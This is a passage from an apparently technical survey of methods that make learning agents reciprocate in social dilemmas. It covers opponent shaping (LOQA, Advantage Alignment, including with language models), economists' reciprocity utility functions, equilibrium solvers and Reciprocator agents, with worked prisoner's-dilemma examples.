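Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found a cheaper way to shape a partner. Instead of predicting how the partner's parameters will change, a LOQA agent assumes that the partner tends to choose moves with high action values. The action value Q₂(s, b) is the total payoff that the partner can expect after making move b in state s. The assumed probability of that move is

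π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

with the sum taken over all the partner's possible moves b′. The agent's own policy affects these values. If it starts defecting after its partner defects, defecting becomes worth less to the partner, which will then do it less often. If it cooperates after cooperation, cooperating becomes worth more. The agent can estimate these effects from ordinary games and include them in its update, with no need to differentiate through a learning step.

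LOQA agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. In three-by-three Coins, they scored an average of 0.30 with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, LOQA averaged −0.05 and POLA did about as well at −0.03, but POLA needed eight hours of training and LOQA needed two. On larger grids, where retaliating takes more steps, every LOQA run met the researchers' strictest standard up to six by six, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than three by three.

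Aghajohari and colleagues also noticed a problem that may affect other learned reciprocators. After a while, their agents cooperated in nearly every game, and with so few defections to learn from, they became less likely to retaliate. In Coins, training the agents against stored earlier versions of themselves made them more cooperative with each other and harder for a constant defector to exploit.

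Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed from LOQA, makes the calculation simpler still. An advantage is how much better a player can expect to do after a particular combination of moves than it expected to do beforehand. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

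A*₁,ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βδ · (Σₖ₍<ₜ₎ δ^(t−k) · A₁,ₖ) · A₂,ₜ

where A₁,ₜ and A₂,ₜ are the two players' advantages in round t, the sum runs over earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the agent learns to make moves that help its partner. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and the agent learns to make moves that hurt its partner.

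Suppose both players in the running game begin by cooperating at random half the time, with β at 1 and δ at 0.96. Cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the partner. If the partner cooperated last round, the agent did better than expected by 1, averaging over its own moves. The modified advantage of cooperating is then −0.5 + 0.92, or 0.42, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the partner defected last round, the agent did worse than expected by 1, so the modified advantage is −0.5 − 0.92, or −1.42, and cooperation becomes less likely. The effects of earlier rounds cancel out on average because the players are still moving at random. The agent has started to learn tit-for-tat, and in experiments Duque and colleagues' agents ended up with a policy that closely resembled it.

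LOLA and LOQA provably shape their partners through similar products of advantages, though the proof for LOLA needs a restrictive assumption about how the policy is represented. This suggests the methods share a mechanism, even though their assumptions about the partner look quite different.

### Is this a reciprocity preference in disguise?

I don't think Advantage Alignment builds in a preference for reciprocity, which opponent shaping is supposed to do without. Its formula looks a lot like a rule for returning good for good and harm for harm, but the extra term that creates this resemblance is part of the learning method, not the objective. Duque and colleagues derive the term from the agent's own expected payoff and prove that its average effect is zero when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and the term only affects which equilibrium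 the players reach. A reciprocity preference like P's bonus changes the agent's objective, so it can change the equilibria. The extra term also has δ as a factor, so it vanishes when there is no future, whereas P's bonus is the same in every round, including the last.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, argue that Advantage Alignment also has a bias towards cooperation early in training. While the agent is improving, its estimates of future payoffs lag behind its actual results. The sum of its past advantages is then positive on average, so it learns to help its partners whatever they have done. The bias fades as the estimates catch up. If this is right, Advantage Alignment avoids mutual defection partly through reciprocity and partly through unconditional cooperation early in training.

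The same paper tests the method in a climate simulation with five companies and three investors. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended up with more total wealth than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the ordinary learners received rewards for investing responsibly. This is evidence that shaping can work with more than two players, although it is harder to tell in this setting whether the agents are reciprocating.

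### Language models

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment only changes the learner's score for how good a move was. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model.

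They first showed that language models can fail in the same way as the small networks of 2017. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from several families against themselves, and called the moves "A" and "B" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated some of the time at first but ended up defecting, so training for their own payoff removed whatever cooperative habits they had picked up in earlier training.

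Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and defected against a constant defector after losing the first round. Their average payoff with each other was 2.96 a round. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero and changed nothing else, that average fell to 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. This is good evidence that the shaping term caused the cooperation.

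They also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players talk before dividing some coins. In each round, one player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, but neither knows at first which player it is. Their combined score is highest when they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 with each other, compared with 27.5 for agents trained selfishly in the ordinary way and 49.9 for fully cooperative agents, which were trained to maximise the total. When paired with the fully cooperative agents, Advantage Alignment agents took some advantage of them, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. This is expected of strategic reciprocity, because a selfish agent has no reason to hold back with a partner that never retaliates.

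The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour. All three runs using a different model, Olmo3 7B, with the same settings broke down, and the model produced malformed text.

### What the agent must know about its partner

All these methods try to predict how the partner will respond to the agent, and most need information a stranger would be unlikely to give.

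| Method | How the agent expects its partner to behave | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Takes one naive learning step | Partner's payoffs, step size and policy parameters, or an estimate of the parameters |
| COLA | Shapes the agent in return | Partner's payoffs, parameters and gradients |
| POLA | Improves its payoff without changing its behaviour too much | Partner's payoffs, and its policy or a model of it |
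| M-FOS | No fixed assumption | Partner's recent policies or moves, and many chances to watch it learn |
| LOQA | Favours moves with high action values | Partner's action values, or its payoffs to estimate them from |
| Advantage Alignment | Favours moves with high action values | Partner's advantages, during training |

In the experiments, the partner is often a copy of the agent, or an earlier version of it, so the agent already has this information. An agent that had to learn alongside another company's agent would have to guess the other's payoffs, and if it guessed wrong, it might reward its partner for the wrong things. Training beforehand avoids some of this problem. Once trained, Piche and colleagues' agents need only what they can observe during the game. A new selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against one of these agents, whose policy was held fixed.

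A different approach is to let the agent infer what its partner is like during play. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) give their agents long records of past interaction, which contain evidence of how the partner has been learning. The agents adjust their behaviour to this evidence, and training them does not require higher-order derivatives.

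*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) combines this kind of inference with planning. The agent uses a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next move, observation and reward from the game so far. The model first trains on 200,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds each between randomly generated players, then on games the agent has played. To choose a move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds with the model and favours moves that lead to higher estimated payoffs.

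This agent doesn't need to be told what learning rule its partner follows. If the partner has been answering defection with defection, an accurate model will predict more of the same, and the agent will find in its simulations that defecting lowers its own reward. But because the model learns from experience, its predictions could be badly wrong for a partner unlike any in its training.

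## Reciprocity written into the utility function

Opponent shaping leaves the agent's objective selfish, but a designer can instead write a reciprocity preference into the objective. Agent P's bonus is a crude preference of this kind, because it depends only on moves. If a partner cooperates because it has no other option, P reciprocates as though the partner had chosen to help.

Economists have written more careful utility functions to describe people, and in most of them an agent's response depends on what its partner intended.

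### Neither altruism nor a taste for equality

An altruist values its partner's payoff however the partner behaves. In the running game, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, an altruist will cooperate with everyone, including defectors, if it values each unit of its partner's payoff at more than half a unit of its own, and with no one if it values it at less. Rabin (1993) uses a similar game in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* to argue that if people cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect when they expect defection, their concern for the other player must depend on what that player does.

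Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, comes closer. In the model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player with payoff x₁ whose partner gets x₂ has the utility

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

where α measures how much it minds being behind and β how much it minds being ahead. Against a cooperator, it gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 3β by defecting, so it cooperates if β is at least one third. Against a defector, it gets −3α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects. In this game it looks just like a reciprocator. But its utility depends only on the final payoffs and not on how they came about. If its partner had no choice but to cooperate, it would cooperate all the same, to avoid coming out ahead. It also has no reason to punish a defector when punishing costs both sides the same amount, because the gap between them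 stays as it was.

### Why beliefs have to enter the payoffs

To judge a partner's intentions, an agent has to consider what the partner expected. In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998) give an example in which player 1 can either end the game, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1, or pass the move to player 2. Passing is kind if player 1 expects player 2 to choose an option that gives player 2 a payoff of 2, but unkind if player 1 expects player 2 to end up with less than 1. Player 2 can't observe this expectation, so its response depends on what it believes player 1 expected.

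In a psychological game, payoffs depend on such beliefs as well as on moves. The economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced these games in 1989. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available given its beliefs, and all beliefs are correct, including beliefs about beliefs. A player's beliefs stay fixed when it considers switching to another strategy, so it compares its equilibrium payoff with what it would get by surprising a partner who expects the equilibrium.

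Rabin shows that, in general, an ordinary payoff matrix can't capture the feelings if it leaves out beliefs. Suppose two people want to spend an evening together, and player 1 prefers the opera while player 2 prefers the boxing. If both expect to meet at the boxing, player 2 does player 1 no harm by going there, and player 1 strictly prefers to go too. But if player 1 believes that player 2 is going to the boxing while expecting player 1 to be at the opera, player 1 sees player 2 as spoiling the evening for both of them out of spite. If the stakes are low enough, player 1 then strictly prefers to stay at the opera and spoil the evening in return. Player 2 makes the same move in both cases, but player 1's best reply differs. A matrix has only one entry for each pair of moves, so it can't make both replies strictly best.

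### Rabin's model in the running game

Rabin measures how kind a player is by comparing what it gives the other player with what it could have given:

f = (g − e) / (h − m)

Here g is the payoff the player gives the other, h is the most it could have given, and m is the least. The reference point e, which Rabin calls the equitable payoff, is halfway between h and the least the player could have given without waste. A choice is wasteful if another choice would have left one player better off and neither worse off. All four values are calculated for the move the player expects the other to make.

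Player 1's utility is then

U₁ = π₁ + f̃₂ · (1 + f₁)

where π₁ is its material payoff, f₁ is its own kindness and f̃₂ is how kind it believes player 2 is being. If f̃₂ is positive, player 1 gains by being kind, and if f̃₂ is negative, it gains by being unkind.

If every payoff in the running game is multiplied by X, mutual cooperation gives each player 2X. When the partner cooperates, the agent can give it 2X or 0. The midpoint is X, so cooperating has a kindness of (2X − X)/2X, or 1/2, and defecting has a kindness of −1/2. When the partner defects, the agent can give it 3X or X, and the two values are again 1/2 and −1/2.

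| What both players expect | Agent's utility if it cooperates | Agent's utility if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 2X + ½ · (1 + ½) = 2X + ¾ | 3X + ½ · (1 − ½) = 3X + ¼ |
| Mutual defection | 0 − ½ · (1 + ½) = −¾ | X − ½ · (1 − ½) = X − ¼ |

If X is at most 1/2, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when both players expect cooperation, so mutual cooperation is what Rabin calls a fairness equilibrium. Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium for any X, because defecting is always better when both players expect defection.

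Being kind rather than unkind to a kind partner adds 1/2 to an agent's utility whatever the size of the payoffs, while the gain from defecting grows with X. In *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, Baumann and Baumann (2025) rechecked the model with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and found a threshold of 1/4. This is consistent with the result here, because defecting on a cooperator gains 2X in their game and only X in this one.

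Rabin intended the preference to matter less as the stakes rise. He expects most people to turn down 10 cents out of a dollar, and very few to turn down a million dollars out of ten million. He proves that with large enough payoffs, players settle only on ordinary Nash equilibria. His agents already defect at X = 1, the scale of the running game, but that result means little because he leaves open what a unit of payoff is worth, and a designer could multiply the kindness term by any weight. Still, large enough stakes would overwhelm any fixed weight. A designer who tested such an agent only in games with small payoffs would get too favourable a picture of it.

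An ordinary matrix can reproduce these choices in the running game. Cooperating is always kind in this game and defecting always unkind, whatever anyone believes, so a designer could enter the four utilities in the table, with the matching values for mismatched moves, and leave beliefs out. But the matrix may no longer reproduce the choices if the partner's options change. If the partner can't defect, its cooperation has a kindness of zero, and an agent with Rabin's utility defects. An agent with the altered matrix still cooperates whenever X is below 1/2, because the matrix doesn't include what else the partner could have done.

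### Updating beliefs during play

Rabin's model treats every game as a single simultaneous choice of strategies. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger point out that this causes a problem when one player moves first. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma with low stakes, the model allows an equilibrium in which the first mover cooperates and the second mover plans to cooperate whatever happens. Planning to cooperate with a defector doesn't lower the second mover's payoff, because the first mover doesn't defect in this equilibrium. But if the first mover did defect, the second mover would be repaying a kindness it had expected but not received.

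Their remedy is to have players revise their beliefs as the game goes on. At each point, a player takes the moves already made as deliberate, judges the other's kindness afresh, and chooses what is best given that judgement. The utility is

U₁ = π₁ + Y · κ₁ · λ₂

where κ₁ is player 1's own kindness, λ₂ is the kindness it perceives in player 2, and Y, which can't be negative, sets how much reciprocity matters to it. Kindness is again the difference between what a player gives and a midpoint, but without Rabin's division by the size of the range.

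In the sequential version of the running game, the partner moves first and the agent sees its move before replying. Suppose the partner cooperates, and the agent believes that it expected cooperation in return. The partner then meant to give the agent 2. If it had defected, the agent would have defected too and got 1. The midpoint is 1.5, so the partner's perceived kindness is 0.5. The agent can now give the partner 2 or 0, so its own kindness is 1 if it cooperates and −1 if it defects. Its utility is

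- 2 + 0.5Y if it cooperates
- 3 − 0.5Y if it defects

and it cooperates if Y is at least 1.

If the partner defects, its perceived kindness is −0.5. The agent gets −0.5Y by cooperating and 1 + 0.5Y by defecting, so it defects whatever Y is. It gives up no material payoff by punishing a defector here. A selfish agent would also defect, so the preference changes the agent's behaviour only after the partner has cooperated.

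When Y is between 1/2 and 1, the only equilibrium is for the agent to cooperate with probability 2 − 1/Y, which rises from 0 to 1 over this range. A partner that cooperates while expecting the agent to defect means to give it 3, so its perceived kindness is 1, compared with 0.5 for a partner that expects cooperation. The agent would prefer to cooperate if the partner expected defection and to defect if the partner expected cooperation, so either expectation would be wrong. Below 1/2, the agent always defects.

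Two reciprocators can end up worse off than a reciprocator paired with a selfish first mover. Suppose the second mover has a Y above 1 and so repays cooperation. A selfish first mover will cooperate, because it gets 2 that way and 1 by defecting. A first mover with a Y above 1 may also cooperate, but there is another equilibrium in which it defects because it believes that the second mover expects defection and intends to defect in response. Giving the first mover 1 when it could have had 3 counts as unkind, so the first mover accepts 1 instead of 2 to be unkind in return. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger call such equilibria self-fulfilling prophecies.

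Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's utility function also responds to stakes in the opposite way to Rabin's. Both kindness terms are in units of payoff, so if all payoffs are multiplied by X, the material payoff grows with X and the reciprocity term with X². The second mover then repays cooperation if Y is at least 1/X, a threshold that falls as the stakes rise. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger acknowledge that it is odd for the reciprocity term to be in dollars squared when payoffs are in dollars. They suggest that one could take the square root of the absolute value of the kindness terms' product and keep the product's sign, which would remove X from the condition. They kept the simpler version because it makes the examples easier to calculate.

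Higher stakes can make the agent more willing to reciprocate, less willing, or neither, depending on the formula. Experiments can test which response people show, but the designer of an artificial agent has to choose one.

### Outcomes as well as intentions

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, argue that people respond to both outcomes and intentions. They asked 111 students how kind or unkind it would be for someone dividing 10 francs to keep 8 and give them 2, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average answer was −71.9 when the other person could have chosen any division. When this was the only division possible, the students still rated it unkind, but much less so, at −31.5 on average.

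In their model, a partner's perceived kindness is the product of two numbers. The first is the payoff the agent expects minus the payoff the partner expects. The second is 1 if the partner had a real alternative, and otherwise ε, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about unintended outcomes. The agent's utility is its material payoff plus the product of ρ, this kindness, and the amount by which the agent's move raises or lowers the partner's payoff relative to what the partner expected.

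In the sequential running game, suppose the partner has cooperated and expects the agent to do the same with probability p. The partner expects 2p for itself and 3 − p for the agent, so its kindness is 3 − 3p. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent 1 and raises the partner's payoff by 2. The agent is indifferent between the two when

ρ · (3 − 3p) · 2 = 1

which gives p = 1 − 1/(6ρ), provided that ρ is above 1/6. With ρ at 1, the agent returns cooperation five times out of six. The probability never reaches 1, because if cooperation were certain, both players would expect 2 and the partner would not have been generous at all.

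The table compares what a second mover with each kind of preference does in this game. It assumes that the altruist puts a weight above 1/2 on the partner's payoff, the inequity-averse agent has β of at least 1/3, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's agent has Y above 1, and Falk and Fischbacher's agent has ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Preference | Partner chose to cooperate | Partner had to cooperate | Partner defected |
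|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Inequity aversion | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Falk and Fischbacher | Cooperates with probability 5/6 | Cooperates with probability 2/3 | Defects |

Falk and Fischbacher's model may describe people better, but it compares one player's payoff directly with the other's, which is a drawback for artificial agents. The comparison makes sense when both players receive francs, but two agents trained by different companies may have rewards on different scales. Adding 100 to every reward one of them receives would make everything it did look greedy. The models of Rabin and of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid this problem because they compare what a player gave with what the same player could have given.

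### The reference point

That comparison depends on which alternatives count. Suppose each player in the running game can also blow everything up, which gives both players −100. If the range ran from the worst to the best payoff the agent could give a cooperating partner, it would run from −100 to 2, with a midpoint of −49. Defecting, which leaves the partner with 0, would then look very kind. An artificial agent often has many destructive actions available that it would never take, so its designer needs to take this problem seriously.

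Both models exclude wasteful choices from the lower end of the range but define waste differently. Rabin judges whether a choice is wasteful given what the player expects the other to do. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger call a choice wasteful only if some alternative would be at least as good for everyone however the other player responds, and better for someone in at least one case.

In the sequential game, the rule for excluding wasteful choices determines whether the agent repays cooperation at all. As Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger explain in *Modelling Kindness* (2018), if the first mover expects its cooperation to be returned, it expects each player to get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Under Rabin's rule, defecting is then wasteful and is left out of the comparison. Cooperating is the only choice left, so it isn't kind, and the second mover has nothing to repay. Under Dufwenberg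 and Kirchsteiger's rule, defecting still counts because the second mover might have responded differently, so cooperating is kind.

The disagreement is about whether a favour is still a kindness if the giver expects to gain from it. This matters when reciprocators meet strategic agents. S, the selfish agent of the first section, cooperates only because it expects to profit. A second mover that follows Rabin's rule will not repay S for that, and if S knows this, it will not cooperate. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger argue that friends who treat us well are kind even if they expect to benefit from the friendship. They also object that Rabin's rule makes kindness change abruptly. In the running game, on their measure of kindness, a first mover's cooperation has a kindness of about 0.75 when the first mover thinks the chance of repayment is just under one half, and zero when it thinks the chance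 is just over.

In one of Rabin's examples, a partner leaving a business can split the profits now, for 5X each, or leave the money in and trust the other partner to share it later, for 6X each. Rabin's model predicts that the other partner would take all 12X, because the first was only trying to earn more. Rabin thought it plausible that people would reward the trust instead, and suggested adding that motive to the model.

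Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's own rule also has a flaw, which the economists Andrea Isoni and Robert Sugden found. In their game, player 1 can hold on to its money, which leaves both players with 0, or send it to player 2, who then chooses between two outcomes. One gives each player 1. The other gives player 1 a half, and player 2 loses a half in one version of the game and gains a half in the other. Sending is at least as good for player 2 in the version with the gain, so it should count as at least as kind. But in that version sending is better for both players whatever player 2 does, so the rule drops holding from the comparison as wasteful, and sending counts as having no kindness. In the version with the loss, holding could be better for player 2, so it stays in the comparison, and sending counts as kind if player 1 expects player 2 to choose the outcome that gives each player 1.

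*Modelling Kindness* repairs the definition by looking only at the payoff of the player who is choosing. A choice is now wasteful if another would have been at least as good for that player in every case and better in some. Under this rule, holding is wasteful in both versions, so sending is neutral in both. The revision applies only to the lower end of the range. The upper end still includes every choice, so generosity that lowers the giver's own payoff still counts as kind, and the results for the running game don't change. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger report that the old and new rules agree in every other game they have encountered. Still, economists used the old definition widely, in games with two or three moves, for twenty years before anyone noticed the flaw. A designer who writes a kindness function for a complicated environment should expect to find more flaws.

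### Several equilibria, some of them hostile

Even with a satisfactory definition of kindness, the utility function alone doesn't determine how the agent will behave. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in the low-stakes running game, and as Baumann and Baumann note, the theory gives no way to tell which one strangers will play. A designer would have to add a rule for what to expect of a new partner, just as tit-for-tat needs a rule for its opening move.

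Rabin proves that every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, as long as the kindness function is continuous. This is because a player has to give something up to be kind but can be unkind out of selfishness alone. So no game guarantees that two agents with Rabin's preferences will treat each other well.

A reciprocity preference can make agents do harm that selfish agents would avoid. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, both get −2X. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 2X. If both swerve, each gets X. A selfish driver swerves if sure that the other won't. For a driver with Rabin's utility, the other's refusal to swerve has a kindness of −1, since it hurts both of them. Crashing then gives a utility of −2X and swerving gives −1, so if X is below 1/2, both drivers keep going. The same preference that supports cooperation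 in the prisoner's dilemma here leads each driver to punish the other for a collision that both expect.

Reciprocity is harder to model with more than two players. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger add up a player's reciprocity terms for each of the others. But as Rabin observed, an agent deciding how much to contribute to a shared resource can't help the partners who contributed without also helping those who didn't. Adding up the terms only leads the agent to act on some average of its gratitude and its resentment.

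### Inferring intentions

To apply any of these utilities, an agent has to know what its partner could have done, what payoffs each option would have produced, and what the partner expected the agent to do. The opponent-shaping methods also need a lot of information about the partner, but they use it to predict what the partner will do or learn, and the agent can check those predictions against what happens next. An agent that is wrong about what its partner believed may never find out, because a hostile partner and a mistaken one can make the same moves.

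The theories avoid this problem by assumption. Falk and Fischbacher assume that each player knows how strongly the other cares about reciprocity and outcomes. Rabin restricts his model to games in which players know each other's payoffs, and expects that relaxing this restriction would change behaviour dramatically. Designers could make the assumption more realistic by publishing their agents' utility functions, though an agent's beliefs would remain hidden.

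### Computing the equilibria

Economists usually solve psychological games by hand. Baumann and Baumann wrote a Python program that finds fairness equilibria in which neither player randomises. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium of this kind. In the equilibrium they found for that game, both players choose each move a third of the time.

*Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) added psychological games to PRISM-games, a program for formally verifying multi-agent systems. Since beliefs are correct in equilibrium, the program can replace every belief about a move with the actual probability of that move. It then goes through each combination of moves that the players might use with positive probability, and solves a nonlinear optimisation problem to find the equilibrium with the highest total utility.

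One of their test cases is a small ultimatum game. Player 1 proposes either a fair split of 5 each or a greedy one of 9 for itself and 1 for player 2, and player 2 accepts or rejects. Rejecting the greedy split leaves both with nothing. The utility has the same form as Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, with θ in place of Y. When θ is 0 for both players, the program finds an equilibrium in which player 1 proposes the greedy split and player 2 accepts. When θ is 1 for both, it finds one in which player 1 proposes the fair split and player 2 accepts, with a utility of 14 each. In a related game, player 2's response to the greedy split only decides which player gets 9 and which gets 1. At θ = 1, player 1 again proposes the fair split and player 2 accepts, with a utility of 13 each.

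These are the best equilibria, because the program looks for the highest total. The same utilities also allow a bad equilibrium in the ultimatum game, in which both players expect a greedy proposal and a rejection. Each player then gets a material payoff of 0 and a reciprocity term of 11.25. Player 1's utility would drop to −6.25 if it proposed the fair split, and player 2's would drop to −10.25 if it accepted, so neither gains by changing its move. Verifying that the best equilibrium is fair therefore doesn't show that the agents will reach it.

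The 11.25 includes a gain from mutual hostility, because two unkindnesses multiply to a positive number. Each player therefore rates the feud above an even split without the reciprocity term. Rabin added the 1 in his own formula to prevent this. It doesn't change which move is best, but it ensures that a player who believes the other is treating it badly never ends up with more utility than its material payoff. The difference could matter a lot for an agent that can choose its partners or the games it enters, because the simpler formula might lead it to seek out hostile opponents.

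The method works only for small games. A game with two players and two moves each has nine combinations to check, but one with ten moves each has more than a million. For games with several stages, Kwiatkowska and colleagues allow a player's payoff to depend only on beliefs about the current stage, because solving the game backwards from the end would otherwise fail. A ten-step model of a pedestrian and a car at a crossing, with 506 states, took about a minute to solve.

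The restriction rules out much of reciprocity, because an agent that repays a favour is responding to what its partner did, and meant, at an earlier stage. Because of the restriction, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had to treat the ultimatum game as though both players moved at once, and the program doesn't yet revise beliefs during play in the way Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger require.

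## Learning agents rewarded for reciprocating

Calculating how an agent with a given utility function would act is impractical for all but small games. If a designer can express a preference for reciprocity as a numerical reward after each move, an agent can instead learn a suitable policy by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. Computing that reward requires a program that measures, during play, how much good or harm the players have done each other.

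### Measuring a favour

Reciprocators, the agents that Zhou and colleagues designed, judge a partner's move by its effect on their own expected return. They don't try to work out what the partner believed or intended. Zhou and colleagues call this effect value influence. Player 2's influence on player 1 is

VI₂→₁ = Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) − Σ π₂(b) · Q₁(s, a₁, b)

where Q₁ is the return that player 1 can expect in state s after the two moves a₁ and a₂. The sum runs over every move b that player 2 might have made, weighted by π₂(b), the probability that it makes that move. The sum is therefore a baseline, the return player 1 could expect if player 2 behaved as usual.

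In the running game, a partner that cooperates with probability x gives the agent 2x on average. Based on the immediate payoff alone, the partner's cooperation has an influence of 2 − 2x and its defection has an influence of −2x. If x is one half, these are 1 and −1. The full measure also includes the effect on later rounds.

Unlike the midpoint in Rabin's model, this baseline depends on what the player usually gives and not on what it could have given.

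A Reciprocator has to see both players' moves and rewards. It estimates the baselines with neural networks, which it trains on stored games from several past episodes and updates only periodically. If the baselines immediately followed the partner's latest policy, the partner could make harmful behaviour look normal by repeating it.

### Keeping an account

An agent can't always return a favour immediately. In Coins, for instance, there may be no coin within reach. Each Reciprocator therefore keeps an influence balance, its version of amTFT's debit:

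B(t) = B(t − 1) + VI₂→₁(t) − VI₁→₂(t)

A positive balance means the agent (player 1) owes its partner, and a negative balance means the partner owes the agent. Subtracting the agent's own influence lets the agent bring the balance back to zero. Without that term, a single early harm could lead to endless punishment.

The reciprocal reward is the balance times the influence of the agent's current move:

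R(t) = B(t − 1) · VI₁→₂(t)

The agent gets a reward for helping its partner when it owes the partner, and for harming its partner when the partner owes it. Zhou and colleagues multiply this reward by a weight (5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins) and add it to the game's payoff. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximize the total.

The table follows three rounds of the running game, with the weight at 1 and both baselines fixed at cooperating half the time.

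| Round | Agent | Partner | Balance before | Agent's influence | Reciprocal reward | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | −2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

In round 1 there is nothing to repay. The partner's defection and the agent's cooperation each lower the balance by 1. In round 2 the agent gets a reward of 2 for retaliating, and it would have lost 2 by cooperating. The balance is then back to zero, so in round 3 only the game's payoff matters, and the agent gains 1 by defecting. The agent then owes its partner 2. If the partner cooperates again in round 4, the agent will get 2 + 2 = 4 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting.

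A tit-for-tat player would already have cooperated in round 3, but the Reciprocator responds to the balance over all past rounds. When both players cooperate, their influences cancel and the balance doesn't change. An agent that has never defected gets no reciprocal reward for cooperating with a steady cooperator, but one that has defected once gets 2 in every round it cooperates. With fixed baselines, the agent therefore does best by defecting first to build up a debt. Its partner can remove this advantage by retaliating, since one defection against a cooperating agent cancels a debt of 2.

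### Results in Coins

In the first test in Coins, a Reciprocator played a naive learner, so only one player had the extra reward. The naive learner came to prefer coins of its own colour far more strongly than it did when playing M-FOS, the method that plans over a partner's whole course of learning. Both players earned a positive reward and collected coins at close to the best possible pace, so the naive learner had changed which coins it took rather than just taking fewer. M-FOS instead limited its partner's collecting by reaching the coins first.

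The Reciprocator needed only a fraction of the experience that M-FOS did. Each M-FOS training episode contains 16 ordinary ones, and M-FOS also has to train against partners that start again from scratch. But the Reciprocator still needed a lot of experience, because even an ordinary episode in this experiment was a batch of 2,048 games of 32 steps each, or about 65,000 steps.

Two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins, and each scored about 8 points per 32 steps. Foerster and colleagues had reported about 2 points for LOLA agents that had to model each other from their moves. Zhou and colleagues took that figure from the earlier paper and did not rerun the experiment.

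Coins is a fairly easy test of reciprocity. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that the current positions of players and coins often reveal what the players have just done, so an agent can respond to recent behaviour with little memory. They lacked the computing power to try games designed to require a longer memory.

Zhou and colleagues also raise the objection that giving both players an extra reward for reciprocating, as in the test with two Reciprocators, may turn the social dilemma into a cooperative game. They answer that the reward encourages an agent to influence its partner, which may take the form of cooperation, but does not reward cooperation for its own sake.

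The answer is right about the reward, because an agent with a negative balance gains by doing harm. But a reward can make a dilemma easier without favouring cooperation in every case. Agent P's bonus, for instance, lets two copies of P cooperate even in a known last round. LOLA agents receive only the game's payoff, so the comparison of 8 with 2 is between agents facing different problems. The test against a naive learner is better evidence, because that partner was still playing for the original payoff.

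### Taking a cooperator for granted

A Reciprocator may stop reciprocating once its partner has become reliable. Zhou and colleagues noticed this when they used sampled games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to train a Reciprocator against a naive learner. The Reciprocator first learned something like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner learned to cooperate. Then the Reciprocator began to defect, later went back to cooperating, and kept alternating.

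Their explanation is that the baseline rises as the partner cooperates more often. If the partner in the running game cooperates with probability 0.95, another act of cooperation has an influence of only 0.1, compared with 1 when the partner cooperated half the time. The agent barely counts the partner's cooperation as a favour, so the balance and the reciprocal reward shrink. The game's own payoff then outweighs the reciprocal reward, and the agent starts to exploit its partner like any naive learner.

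Exploitation then brings the reciprocal reward back. The agent's defections put it in debt, so further defections reduce its reward. The partner also begins to defect in response, which makes its moves harder to predict and gives them more influence again. The agent returns to cooperating, the partner becomes predictable again, and the cycle repeats. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with one representative run, in which the cooperation rate rises when the reciprocal reward is positive and falls when it is negative.

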